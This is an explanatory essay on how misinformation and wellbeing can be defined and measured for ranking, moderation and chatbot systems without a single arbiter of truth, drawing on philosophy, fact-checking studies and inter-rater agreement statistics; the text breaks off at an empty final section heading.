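# Defining misinformation and wellbeing for automated systems without a single arbiter of truth

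## What a system needs from a definition

Misinformation, in the broadest sense, is false or misleading content that someone presents as fact, whether or not they mean to deceive. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for the person living it. Over the past decade, reducing misinformation and improving wellbeing have become goals for software. Social media companies want their ranking systems, which choose and order the posts each user sees, to do both. Moderation tools look for false claims to remove or label. Chatbot developers face the same two demands when a user asks about a vaccine or describes a bad week.

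People can use the words "misinformation" and "wellbeing" competently without defining them, but a program can't use them until someone operationalises them, which means turning each into a rule, label or score that the program can compute and act on. This forces decisions that ordinary talk leaves open, such as whether a true statistic under a deceptive headline is misinformation, or whether an evening of funny videos is good for the person who watches them. People disagree about such questions, and many object to a single arbiter, meaning one body, such as a company, a ministry or a panel of experts, whose verdict is final and applies to every user.

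### From a word to an action

Developers usually turn a concept into a written definition, have people label examples by it, and use those examples to train a classifier, a program that learns to label new items. Depending on the classifier's output, a platform may remove a post, attach a warning to it or demote it in the feed, or a chatbot may answer differently. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2022) documents this process in a project called CLARITI. For about eight months, social scientists met regularly with the data scientists building a misinformation detector, and the two groups recorded the choices together.

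The team first framed the task as sorting claims into "factual" and "misinformation", which leaves no category for a claim that is accurate but misleading. It then took labels from 115 fact-checking organisations, whose verdicts on roughly 13,000 claims in 41 languages used different terms, such as "mostly true" and "pants on fire". The team sorted these verdicts into factual, misinformation and other, discarded "other", and counted "half true" as misinformation. That last step was a judgment the data did not require, since a half-true claim is also half false. The team also kept only the claims on which the fact-checkers' verdicts were unanimous. This makes the training data cleaner but excludes disputed claims, which will be common when the tool is in use.

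Who labels the data matters as much as the labelling scheme. Yee (2023), in *Machine learning, misinformation, and citizen science*, compared four classifiers. One tracked stories around the 2016 US election and took its labels from lists of low-credibility sources that journalists and researchers had compiled. For another, paid crowdworkers judged rumours about the 2010 earthquake in Chile. Volunteers from the website Skeptical Science labelled claims for a detector of climate-change denial, and a detector of fake images on the Chinese platform Weibo relied partly on Xinhua, the state news agency. All four groups were judging "misinformation", but they probably didn't mean the same thing by it. *Measuring Falsehood* (2026) argues that researchers who rely on fact-checkers to decide what is true import the fact-checkers' values and present the result as neutral measurement.

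That complaint is fair, but it doesn't justify ignoring fact-checkers. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues think society can accept a bias towards scientists and reputable institutions, and that such a bias may work well. But experts have blind spots. The Blog of the APA's *Threading the Needle* (2026) gives the example of doctors who dismiss what women or disabled patients tell them, and acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to tell a wrongful dismissal from a correct one.

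Once the labels exist, engineers judge the classifier by how well it reproduces them. A perfect score means that it predicts every label the fact-checkers gave, which is a different achievement from being right about the world. It can be a smaller achievement than it sounds, too. About 95% of the CLARITI claims carried the misinformation label, because fact-checkers spend most of their time on falsehoods, so a program that answered "misinformation" every time would have been 95% accurate. (The team reported separate scores for the two categories for this reason.)

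Every classifier makes mistakes, so somebody has to choose which kind to prefer. Suppose a feed carries ten million posts a day, one in a hundred of them misinformation by the chosen definition, and the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It classifies roughly 99% of posts correctly, but it flags more acceptable posts (99,000) than misinformation (90,000). A stricter threshold would flag fewer acceptable posts and miss more misinformation. Statistics alone can't determine the right threshold, because it depends on how bad each kind of error is. Neal Mohan of YouTube said that early in the COVID-19 pandemic the company chose to err on the side of protecting users, even if that meant removing somewhat more videos. The right threshold also depends on what happens to flagged posts. A platform can tolerate more false alarms if human moderators check every flag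 than if the system deletes posts by itself.

For wellbeing, the labels often come from surveys. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method common in industry. A platform asks a small fraction of users about their experience, trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and ranks items partly by those predictions. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time. Choosing the question is a value judgment, because "Was this worth your time?" and "Did this make you happy?" would favour different posts. Teams inside the company make another judgment when a change improves the chosen measure but lowers something else the company cares about, such as how much people use the product, and they have to negotiate which loss to accept.

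Large language models have somewhat shortened the process of applying a definition, since a developer can give a model the written definition and have it label posts directly. People still write the definition, and they need examples with agreed answers to check whether the model applies it as they meant.

### Why the value judgments keep coming back

These judgments come from the words themselves, not from sloppy engineering. Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams's 1985 work, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives "courageous" and "murder" as standard examples. "Red" only describes, while "good" and "wrong", which philosophers call thin, evaluate but describe very little.

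The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave a more exact test in *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence* (2002). A concept is thick if it meets three conditions:

1. Facts guide its application.
2. Applying it licenses conclusions about what someone ought to do.
3. Interests and values settle what falls under it, so that what unites the items is their bearing on something people care about.

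*Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) shows that wellbeing is both a descriptive and an evaluative concept. Parents judge whether a child is well by how the child behaves, and governments use indices. A finding that someone is doing badly is also a reason to help. Deciding which facts count requires a view of what is good for people, which is why researchers still argue over whether wellbeing is a state of mind.

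Misinformation also meets these conditions. Whether a quotation is genuine is a matter of fact, and calling a post misinformation implies that somebody should correct it, or at least stop sharing it. For the third condition, consider a doctored photograph, a fabricated quotation and an accurate crime statistic stripped of its context. Each is apt to mislead people about something they have an interest in getting right, even though the statistic isn't false. Even a definition limited to false statements would have to take people's interests into account, because nobody builds a classifier to catch trivial errors, such as misremembering what one had for breakfast. In *Misinformation Mistakes*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg objects that writers on the subject often run moral and epistemic concerns together, and group claims that have very different evidence behind them. If misinformation is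 a thick concept, we should expect moral and epistemic concerns to be confused, because people using the word can easily settle the moral question and the factual one together.

On a rival view, which Alexandrova and Fabian attribute to Pekka Väyrynen, the evaluation such words carry comes from how people use them rather than from what they mean. The difference matters little for a platform, because it uses the word to demote content, which is evaluative on either view.

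Alexandrova (2016), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, argues that philosophers or elected officials could not settle the evaluative part of a definition once, at the start, and leave engineers with the facts, because value judgments recur all the way down to details of protocol. A researcher who defines wellbeing as authentic happiness must then decide what counts as authentic and how to measure it. The choice of measure also limits what anyone can find. A life satisfaction questionnaire will miss a person who is doing well but complains constantly, and a tally of pleasant and unpleasant feelings will miss an artist who is flourishing but tormented.

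"There is no single arbiter" means that no one body is entitled to settle for everybody what counts as misinformation or as a good life. This is easy to confuse with the claim that there is no truth, but a vaccine either lowers the risk of severe disease or it doesn't, whoever labels the posts about it. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas denies that admitting values into science leads to relativism, although Yee goes further and treats misinformation as relative to a community's preferences about information.

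### Validity, reliability and legitimacy

A measure can fail in several ways, and it helps to have separate words for them.

Validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. Most measures in use are proxies, measurable things that stand in for what people mean. For example, time spent on a page has been used as a proxy for satisfaction. Stray and colleagues point out that if older users read more slowly, the measure will overstate their satisfaction.

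Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same answer when someone repeats it or when different judges apply it. If two raters (people or models) judge the same post under the same guidelines and only one marks it misleading, the label is unreliable for that post. High reliability is easy to get on its own. A rule that flags every post containing the word "vaccine" always gives the same answer for the same post, but it measures the post's topic rather than whether the post is true.

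A standard is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept how it was set. At one food-donation service, for example, donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff worked out together how the software should match surplus food to recipients. An engineer working alone might have produced much the same formula, but Stray and colleagues would not consider the two interchangeable, because people can accept one process and reject the other even when the numbers are the same.

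Machine-learning research has paid very uneven attention to these qualities. According to Yee, nearly all the literature on misinformation classifiers deals with training them, testing them and using their output, and it neglects the earlier stages, when someone decides whose judgments of misinformation the labels will record. Yee (2025) argues in *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation* that communities also change their standards for information over time, so a classifier that matched those standards when it was trained can stop matching them even if its code stays the same.

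### Three ways to handle the value judgment

Alexandrova and Fabian think researchers who work with a thick concept have three options: make the word a technical term, make the value judgment themselves, or seek political legitimacy for that judgment. They had scientists in mind, but a company that builds a feed or a chatbot has the same options at a different scale.

Stipulating a technical definition removes the value judgment from a word. "Wellbeing" in a given paper then means only a score on a life-satisfaction question, much as "mass" in physics need not match its everyday meaning. A platform does the same when it defines misinformation as whatever its partner fact-checkers have rated false. Such definitions are precise and fairly reliable. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended this approach in 1961, arguing that a scientist can report how far something fits an agreed ideal without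 endorsing the ideal. In Alexandrova's reconstruction, such findings take the form "if wellbeing is life satisfaction, then this raises it", and the reader decides whether to accept the condition. An automated system can't leave that decision open. When it removes a post or leaves it up, it acts on millions of people as if the definition were correct. Users also don't read the word in its stipulated sense. Someone who sees a post labelled "misinformation" takes the label as an accusation, however the policy defines it. Alexandrova and Fabian hold that, in research close to policy and law, scientists who retreat to technical terms give up their responsibility to foresee how others will misuse the work.

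A team can make the judgment in-house and defend it by appealing to its own convictions or the consensus of its discipline. Economists have argued this way that wellbeing is getting what one prefers, and psychologists that it is a state of mind. This approach is quick and open about making a judgment, but it risks coercion. Alexandrova and Fabian cite British research that took life satisfaction as its standard, found mental illness to be the strongest influence on it, and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy as the most cost-effective policy. Such a recommendation can lead to therapy being made a condition of unemployment benefit, imposed on people who never agreed that life satisfaction was the thing to maximise. Careful reading doesn't remove this risk, because a definition based on Aristotle or Bentham can still misrepresent the people it is applied to. On a large platform, an in-house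 judgment makes the company the single arbiter. The company typically applies one policy worldwide and offers an appeal form to the people it rules against.

Seeking political legitimacy means defining wellbeing through a process that takes account of the values of the people the measure will affect. Alexandrova and Fabian distinguish the letter of this requirement from its spirit. Some economists call life satisfaction a democratic measure because each respondent decides what matters in their own life, but nobody asked the respondents whether life satisfaction was a fair interpretation of wellbeing. Alexandrova and Fabian tried to do better in their work with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity. Such a process takes time and money, and larger populations require more of both. They concede that long interviews and community discussions may be unwieldy for large populations, where governments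 have used national consultations instead. A platform with users in a hundred countries has no obvious public to consult. If the process produces one definition for everyone, that definition also applies to the people who argued against it.

Alexandrova and Fabian accept that political legitimacy is sometimes not worth what it takes to achieve. They allow technical terms in exploratory theory far from any application, and in-house judgments where a result holds on every definition anyone might choose. An automated system is never far from application, so only the second exception can apply to it. For example, a post selling bleach as a cure for cancer is misinformation on any definition worth considering, so a company that removes it without consulting anybody imposes very little. The company imposes much more when it decides alone in cases where reasonable definitions give different answers.

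### Values engineering

Platforms mostly built classifiers as problems came up, rather than choosing among these strategies on principle. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell named this practice values engineering in *What are you optimizing for?* (2020). People label examples according to some value, and engineers train a classifier on the labels and use it to change what the system recommends.

Clickbait was an early case, because systems that ranked items by expected clicks rewarded lurid headlines. Engineers at Yahoo and Facebook responded by also measuring how long readers spent on the page, and Facebook compared clicks with shares. These hand-made measures could not capture even a concept this simple, and companies moved on to classifiers trained on headlines that people had marked as clickbait. Misinformation was harder to identify, since checking a claim can mean finding a witness. Facebook's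 models mostly recognised suspect websites and accounts, or near-copies of items that someone had already debunked, and they relied on the verdicts of professional fact-checkers and of users who flagged posts as false. Once a company had a classifier, it could train its ranking system to show less of the unwanted material, reject product changes that increased it, or demote individual items as it served them.

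This approach worked for a variety of problems, but only one at a time and usually after the problem was widespread. Each round of user research, data collection and training took months if not years, and a fix could contribute to the next problem. For example, a feed optimised for time spent instead of clicks may carry less clickbait but be harder to put down. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell were most troubled by how problems were chosen. Designers worked on what they could see, which favoured their own moral views and the problems of their own social circles. Users flagged posts and answered surveys, but they seldom had a say in which concept the company would measure or what counted as an instance of it.

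## What "misinformation" can mean

People can disagree about whether something is misinformation even when nobody disputes the facts. In January 2021 the *South Florida Sun Sentinel* reported that Gregory Michael, a doctor, had died shortly after a dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The *Chicago Tribune* republished the story with a headline that began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and then said that the CDC, the US public health agency, was looking into the cause. The headline was accurate, and the article made clear that the authorities had not established a link. But most people who saw the story on Facebook would have read only the headline, and many presumably concluded that the vaccine had killed him. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association presents the story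 as a prime example of health misinformation, while the political scientist Brendan Nyhan doesn't think it useful to call it misinformation.

Researchers disagree about misinformation because they define the word differently. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) mentions a review of health research that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms. Most combine some of these conditions: the content is false, it misleads, someone spreads it with or without intent to deceive, it does harm, or it contradicts experts. Philosophers test such definitions with counterexamples. A definition is too broad if it covers things that competent speakers wouldn't call misinformation, and too narrow if it leaves out things they would.

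### False or misleading

The simplest definition of misinformation is false information, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi defines it this way. *Misinformation* (Zeng and Brennen, 2023) treats falsity as the most widely accepted part of the concept. This definition appeals to engineers because falsity depends only on the claim and the world, so nobody has to study the author's motives or the readers' reactions.

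Taken literally, though, the definition is too broad. Sarcastic remarks are false. *What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) points out that every road map is false too, because it shows roads wider than they are; drawn to scale, they would be too small to see. Doctors also say something false when they tell patients that anticoagulants are "blood thinners", because the drugs don't thin blood.

It is also too narrow, because it leaves out the Tribune headline and much deliberate deception. When pursuers who didn't recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, he truthfully answered that Athanasius was not far away. A television advertisement for Black Flag roach killer showed it beating a rival product but didn't mention that the roaches had been bred to resist the rival's poison.

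Fallis calls information misleading if it is likely to create false beliefs, whether or not it is false itself. Søe (2021), in *A Unified Account of Information, Misinformation, and Disinformation*, uses this idea to define misinformation as unintentionally misleading and disinformation as intentionally misleading, so either can be true. Irony can be false without misleading anyone, in which case it is neither. In *Algorithmic detection of misinformation and disinformation*, Søe concludes that software should look mainly for misleadingness rather than falsity. The Tribune headline is misinformation on this definition if it unintentionally led readers to believe that the vaccine killed Michael.

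The difficulty is that the same content misleads some people and not others. In Fallis's example, a forged letter lures Dr Watson away but doesn't fool Sherlock Holmes. One solution Fallis considers is to ask whether the content would mislead a reasonable person, as the US Federal Trade Commission does with advertising. A moderator could apply that standard, although calling someone "reasonable" is itself a value judgment.

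Misleadingness is also too broad a criterion. An accurate report of a plane crash may leave readers with an exaggerated idea of the danger of flying, but few people would call it misinformation. The criterion also misses some propaganda, which creates no false belief. A government that publishes five contradictory accounts of a massacre may only want people to give up on finding out what happened. In *Knowledge and disinformation*, Simion therefore defines disinformation as content disposed to generate ignorance, and accepts that tracking it would take much more than fact-checking.

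The National Academies committee tried to make the condition testable by requiring evidence that true information actually misleads people, rather than a researcher's impression that it would. Its example is a 2022 *Washington Post* headline which stated, correctly, that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths. This can happen even when a vaccine works well. If 900 of 1,000 vulnerable people are vaccinated and the vaccine cuts their risk of death from 10% to 2%, then 18 vaccinated and 10 unvaccinated people die. Because anti-vaccine groups recirculated the headline so quickly, the committee inferred that they took it to mean that vaccines don't work. This is rather weak evidence that the headline misled anyone, since people who already distrusted the vaccine had reason to share it anyway.

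### Intent

A well-known classification by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan (2017) separates content by the aims of the people who spread it. *Fake News!* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023) presents misinformation in this scheme as misleading content spread without intent to mislead, disinformation as false content spread in order to mislead, and malinformation as accurate content spread in order to mislead. Someone who says that science shows vaccines cause autism, knowing this is false, is spreading disinformation. Someone who says only that *The Lancet* published an article linking the two may be spreading malinformation, because the statement is true but omits that the journal retracted the article in 2010.

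Under this scheme, the right label for the Tribune headline depends on what an editor was thinking. The label can also change as people share a post. If one person blames climate change on sunspots while knowing this is false, and another believes the claim and passes it on, the same words are disinformation from the first account and misinformation from the second. Software that labels posts can't easily use a category that depends on the intent of each person who shares them. For reasons like these, the National Academies committee left intent out of its definition of misinformation, and Zeng and Brennen recommend that most empirical research do the same.

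Intent is an imperfect guide even to disinformation. Fallis imagines someone who lies to the police about where a friend is hiding but accidentally names the right place, so the information doesn't mislead them. People who sincerely believe a conspiracy theory may run a website that promotes it, and gain readers because the theory is persuasive. They don't intend to deceive anyone, but it is no accident that their readers end up with false beliefs. Fallis defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading. It can acquire this function because someone intends it to mislead, or because its source systematically benefits when people are misled.

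This definition covers the conspiracy website, but it might also count the Tribune headline as disinformation if newspapers reliably gain clicks from alarming suggestions. Weatherall and O'Connor object that false vaccine warnings sincerely shared by worried parents can also have the function of misleading, so the definition blurs the distinction it was supposed to draw. They prefer to call all of these cases "misinformation" and describe the particular kind when it matters.

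Kate Starbird, who researches election misinformation, thinks it is a mistake to look at items individually. Disinformation campaigns often amplify selected news stories, most or all of which can be true. A classifier that checks posts one at a time would miss such a campaign.

### Harm

Some definitions require misinformation to be potentially harmful as well as false, and platforms' moderation policies often focus on potential harm. Focusing on harm means a company doesn't have to police trivial errors. But harm is a poor test by itself. A fabricated anecdote about a long-dead politician may hurt nobody, and an accurate report of a side effect may put some people off a vaccine that would have protected them.

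It is also hard to show that a given falsehood did harm. In spring 2020, methanol poisoning sickened almost 6,000 people in Iran and killed some 800, and news stories blamed a rumour that alcohol protected against COVID-19. Later research suggested that most of the victims had been drinking bootleg alcohol for pleasure or escape. The National Academies committee left harm out of its definition partly because it is still unclear how much harm misinformation does.

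Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to answer that question for vaccine stories on Facebook in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They reasoned that a story's impact depends on how many people see it and how much it changes their minds.

To measure the first, they ran two online experiments, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and reported before and after how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine. A single debunked item lowered their willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average, although the effect varied substantially between items. The other experiment tested 90 popular vaccine stories from Facebook on 10,122 people in the same way, while separate raters scored the headlines for plausibility, familiarity, political slant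 and other features. The only feature that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once the researchers took this into account, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

They then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to extrapolate from these 130 items to 13,206 vaccine links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They combined these predictions with Facebook's view counts. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. The Tribune story alone received 54.9 million, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Flagged links had a larger effect on each person who saw them, but few people did. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on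 the paper, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. In an exploratory analysis, the team estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users hadn't seen this content.

These estimates rest on what people said they would do just after reading a headline. They also leave out videos, photos and text posts without links. Facebook was pushing flagged links down the feed, which probably helped keep their audience small, so the small audience doesn't show that flagging was pointless.

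For a definition, though, the most important point is that the experiments measured whether a story put people off vaccination, not whether it gave them a false belief. An accurate and balanced report of a rare side effect could count as vaccine-sceptical alongside the Tribune headline. A platform that demoted the whole category would hide some true information people need to judge a risk.

### Contradicting the experts

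*Defining Misinformation and Understanding its Bounded Nature* (Vraga and Bode, 2020) defines misinformation as information that is incorrect by the best evidence available from relevant experts at the time. The National Academies committee similarly defines misinformation about science as information that asserts or implies claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time", where weight means the quality of the evidence as well as its quantity.

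Such definitions replace truth, which nobody can look up, with something a moderator can at least try to find out. They also make the label provisional. Early in the pandemic, experts thought that the coronavirus spread through contaminated surfaces, and they later concluded that it was airborne. Under such a definition, the claim that it was airborne would have been misinformation at first but not later. The early advice about surfaces wouldn't have counted as misinformation, even though it was largely mistaken. Facebook had a similar problem in 2021, when it stopped removing claims that the virus was man-made. Defenders of the definition can fairly reply that moderators can't use evidence that doesn't exist yet.

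Whether the Tribune headline counts as misinformation under this definition depends on what it implied. If it implied that COVID-19 vaccines were generally dangerous, it contradicted the evidence. If it implied only that this dose had killed this man, there was little evidence to contradict, because the CDC was still investigating.

Live scientific disputes are harder because experts may accuse one another of spreading misinformation. Researchers have long argued about whether women should start breast-cancer screening at 40 or 50, and some have made this accusation in peer-reviewed journals. The National Academies committee notes that the data support either recommendation. People who favour 40 care most about finding cancers and accept more false alarms, while those who favour 50 care more about avoiding overdiagnosis and saving scarce resources. Calling either side misinformed would present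 a disagreement over values as a factual error. Martin (2024), in *What's Wrong with Misinformation?*, finds this pattern in several studies of COVID misinformation, where the researchers assumed they had the truth and so ended up supporting scientific orthodoxy by default.

Outside science, there may be no relevant experts. Zeng and Brennen observe that current political claims are usually open to challenge, and no professional body can certify whether a minister has kept a promise.

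### Satire, forecasts and opinions

Satirists knowingly write false stories, but Fallis excludes satire from disinformation because it misleads people only by accident. Iran's state news agency, for example, once reported a fake Gallup poll from the satirical *Onion* as news. That reason no longer applies when somebody posts a screenshot of a satirical story with the publication's name cropped out. Harris (2024), in *Higher-order misinformation*, allows for such cases by treating misinformation as whatever is prone to distort people's thinking, which can depend on where they encounter it. A classifier that sees only the text can't distinguish the original story from the cropped screenshot.

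Forecasts pose another problem because nobody can check them when the platform has to decide whether to recommend them. If a commentator posts in March that an epidemic will be over by June, even the outcome in June won't settle whether the post was misinformation, since a good forecaster who gives many outcomes a 70% chance should be wrong about three times in ten. The platform could compare the forecast with what experts expect, but this would penalise dissenters who turn out to be right. It is safer to check the claims about the present that support the forecast, for example that the data are real, and to check whether the commentator has hidden their own uncertainty.

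Opinions often contain factual claims. A parent who writes that healthy children shouldn't have a vaccine may be misinformed about its risks, or may understand the risks and be unwilling to accept them. The post could be worded the same way in either case, and a moderator who can't tell which it is should probably leave it alone.

### What researchers mean by the word

In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) asked 150 academics who had worked on the subject to choose among six definitions. The most popular, with 43%, was "false and misleading information". Another 30% chose the same phrase with "spread unintentionally" added, and 11% chose "false information" alone. In total, about 85% chose a definition that includes misleading content. Yet most experiments on misinformation use news that fact-checkers have rated false, so they study only part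 of what most researchers count as misinformation.

Method made a difference. Some 57% of qualitative researchers, but only 30% of quantitative ones, chose a definition that required the spread to be unintentional. There was broad agreement that pseudoscience (85%) and conspiracy theories (79%) are misinformation, and 77% disagreed that satire is. Disciplines split over content that is slanted or sensational without necessarily being false:

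| Share who consider it misinformation | Psychologists | Social scientists | Political scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 72% | 51% | 36% |
| Hyperpartisan headlines | 64% | 49% | 23% |
| Clickbait headlines | 54% | 57% | 22% |

A company that hired psychologists to write its labelling guidelines might therefore get a much broader category than one that hired political scientists. The sample is limited because the team recruited partly through personal recommendations and most respondents came from the Global North. Some of the differences may also be differences in wording, because the survey didn't define "propaganda" or "hyperpartisan" and the disciplines may use these words differently. Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist who studies misinformation, told *Science* that researchers don't need a shared definition but go wrong by assuming they already have one.

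### How to establish that something is false

Even the narrowest definition requires someone to establish that a claim is false. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, argue that the field has no reliable way to do this. Researchers rely on fact-checkers or on scientific consensus, but they must first judge which fact-checkers to trust and what counts as a consensus. Fact-checkers sometimes disagree, and when they agree they may share a bias. Without an independent test, a finding that some trait predicts belief in misinformation could mean only that the trait predicts belief in ideas the researchers dislike.

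Uscinski and colleagues also object to broad definitions because a reader can't tell whether an item labelled "misinformation" is supposed to be false, misleading or manipulative. They want researchers who call something misleading to show that it can mislead people, noting that the researchers themselves have presumably not been misled. They also suggest plainer descriptions, such as "disputed by fact-checkers" or "contrary to a scientific consensus".

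A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects more broadly to "misleading" because almost any article leaves out some evidence and frames the rest. Each side in an argument can therefore call the other's work misleading, and the definition ends up covering speech that somebody merely disagrees with.

Defenders of a broader definition mostly reply that a narrower one leaves out too much. Jevin West, a computational social scientist, says plenty of true claims are completely misleading, and counts them as misinformation. Zeng and Brennen accept that facts in politics are often contested, but deny that this leads to relativism. They note that nobody could detect or debunk misinformation without distinguishing accurate claims from false ones. The National Academies committee doesn't claim certainty, since its definition refers to the evidence at the time.

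Uscinski and colleagues are right that a fact-check is not the same thing as the truth, but their argument is weaker against clear cases than they suggest. They write that nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim, but people can believe one if they haven't seen the evidence or don't trust it, as with the story that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. We don't need a complete theory of truth to reject that story. The argument is much stronger against the label "misleading", because even the evidence may not settle what a headline implied. Their plainer descriptions would improve platform labels, because "two fact-checkers dispute this" gives users a claim they can check.

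### Narrow and broad definitions

The definition also affects how large the problem appears. The Pulitzer Center cites a 2020 paper in *Science Advances* which found that fabricated news made up only 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, reject the conclusion that misinformation is too rare to matter. They find that its prevalence is not negligible "if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied", and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviour. So part of this dispute is about how broadly to define misinformation, which counting more posts can't resolve.

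Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, reply that misinformation shapes the form false beliefs take but doesn't cause behaviour such as refusing a vaccine. In their view, mistrust and polarisation explain both why people accept misinformation and why they act as they do. If they are right, any definition that requires harm has a serious problem, because an item would qualify only if it affected someone's behaviour. The experiments by Allen, Watts and Rand are some evidence against the strongest version of this view, since seeing a single false item made people less willing to take the vaccine. But the experiments measured willingness rather than vaccination, and a review of 759 misinformation studies found that fewer than 1% looked at what participants later did. This dispute doesn't affect definitions based on falsity or misleadingness.

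A narrow definition is easier to apply. If misinformation means claims that fact-checkers have rated false, a company can look up the ratings, users can see the grounds for a decision, and mistakes are fairly easy to contest. But this definition misses most misleading content and, judging by the evidence from Facebook in early 2021, may miss most of the harm. A broader definition would have covered the Tribune story, but someone would have had to decide what the headline implied, which readers would take it that way, and whether that justified demoting an accurate sentence in a mainstream newspaper. A company could reasonably use the narrow definition for removing posts and the broad one for adding context, because a mistaken note harms the author much less than a mistaken deletion.

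## How far judges of misinformation agree

A company can test any definition of misinformation by having several judges apply it independently to the same posts and seeing how often they agree. This measures reliability rather than validity, since judges who share a mistake will also agree. But low agreement is a problem in any case, because what happens to a post then depends partly on who reviews it.

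### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement can mislead when most posts are acceptable. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 posts and each flags 100 as misinformation. If 50 of those posts are the same, the raters agree on 90% of all posts, even though each let through half of what the other flagged. If each had picked 100 posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% (10 posts that both flagged and 810 that neither did).

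Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides the result by the most that the raters could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two raters had each flagged half the posts and agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Researchers often interpret kappa using a 1977 convention, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reproduces: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

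Kappa, too, can mislead when nearly every item gets the same label. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people scored medical conversations. On one measure, 97% of their scores were identical, but kappa was −0.01, because almost every conversation got the top score and chance alone would have produced nearly the same agreement. It is safest to look at both percent agreement and kappa.

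### Professional fact-checkers

For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues hired three experienced fact-checkers to research 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, selecting for civic and health topics, wide sharing and signs that a story might be misleading. The fact-checkers independently rated each article on seven questions related to accuracy and labeled it true, misleading, false or "can't tell".

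All three judges chose the same category for 49% of the articles, two of the three agreed on another 42%, and all three differed on the remaining 9%. A version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.38. The judges' average scores on the seven questions correlated at 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They agreed less about political articles (0.56) than about the rest (0.69).

The researchers discussed a first batch of 20 articles with the fact-checkers and concluded that their disagreements were real and reasoned, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain them. Four political journalists who rated the same articles agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.67. An earlier comparison of ratings by FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations, found agreement of 0.66.

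The CLARITI team kept only the claims that its fact-checkers judged unanimously, a rule that would have excluded half of these articles. If a developer keeps everything but relies on one fact-checker, the classifier will learn that person's quirks along with the definition. Averaging several people's ratings helps. The average rating of the three fact-checkers correlated at 0.81 with that of the four journalists, much higher than the correlations between individuals in either group.

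How well experts agree also depends on the question. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) had two cancer specialists read 400 Reddit posts about cancer. On whether a post contained misinformation, their kappa was 0.85, probably higher than it would be on ordinary posts, because the team had selected posts on which several language models agreed. When both specialists saw misinformation, they also classified its type and rated its risk, and kappa fell to 0.30 on each. The low figure for type partly reflects lopsided categories, and a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.60 for type but only 0.32 for risk. A platform that removes only harmful misinformation would therefore be relying on a judgment that two specialists often made differently, even with the same detailed guidelines.

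### Ratings of whole news sources

Checking articles one by one takes a long time, so researchers often rate publishers instead. Journalists at the company NewsGuard, for example, score news sites for reliability from 0 to 100, and anyone using these scores can treat every link to a low-scoring site as suspect.

Judges agree more when they rate publishers. Allen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which lay people's ratings of publishers correlated very highly with those of fact-checkers. Different lists of bad sources can also support the same finding. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* tracked how often American politicians linked to untrustworthy sites, and found a similar rise among Republicans with NewsGuard's scores and with an independently compiled list. On the second list, the share of Republicans' links that went to such sites rose from 5.9%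 in 2016–18 to 11.3% in 2020–22, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%.

But source ratings are this reliable because it is easier to judge a publisher than an individual article. Every article gets its publisher's score, regardless of its own accuracy, so the Tribune's headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination would presumably have passed. Source ratings can also be unfair to small publishers when lay people do the rating, because they overwhelmingly distrust outlets they haven't heard of, including new or niche ones that are accurate.

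### Balanced panels of lay people

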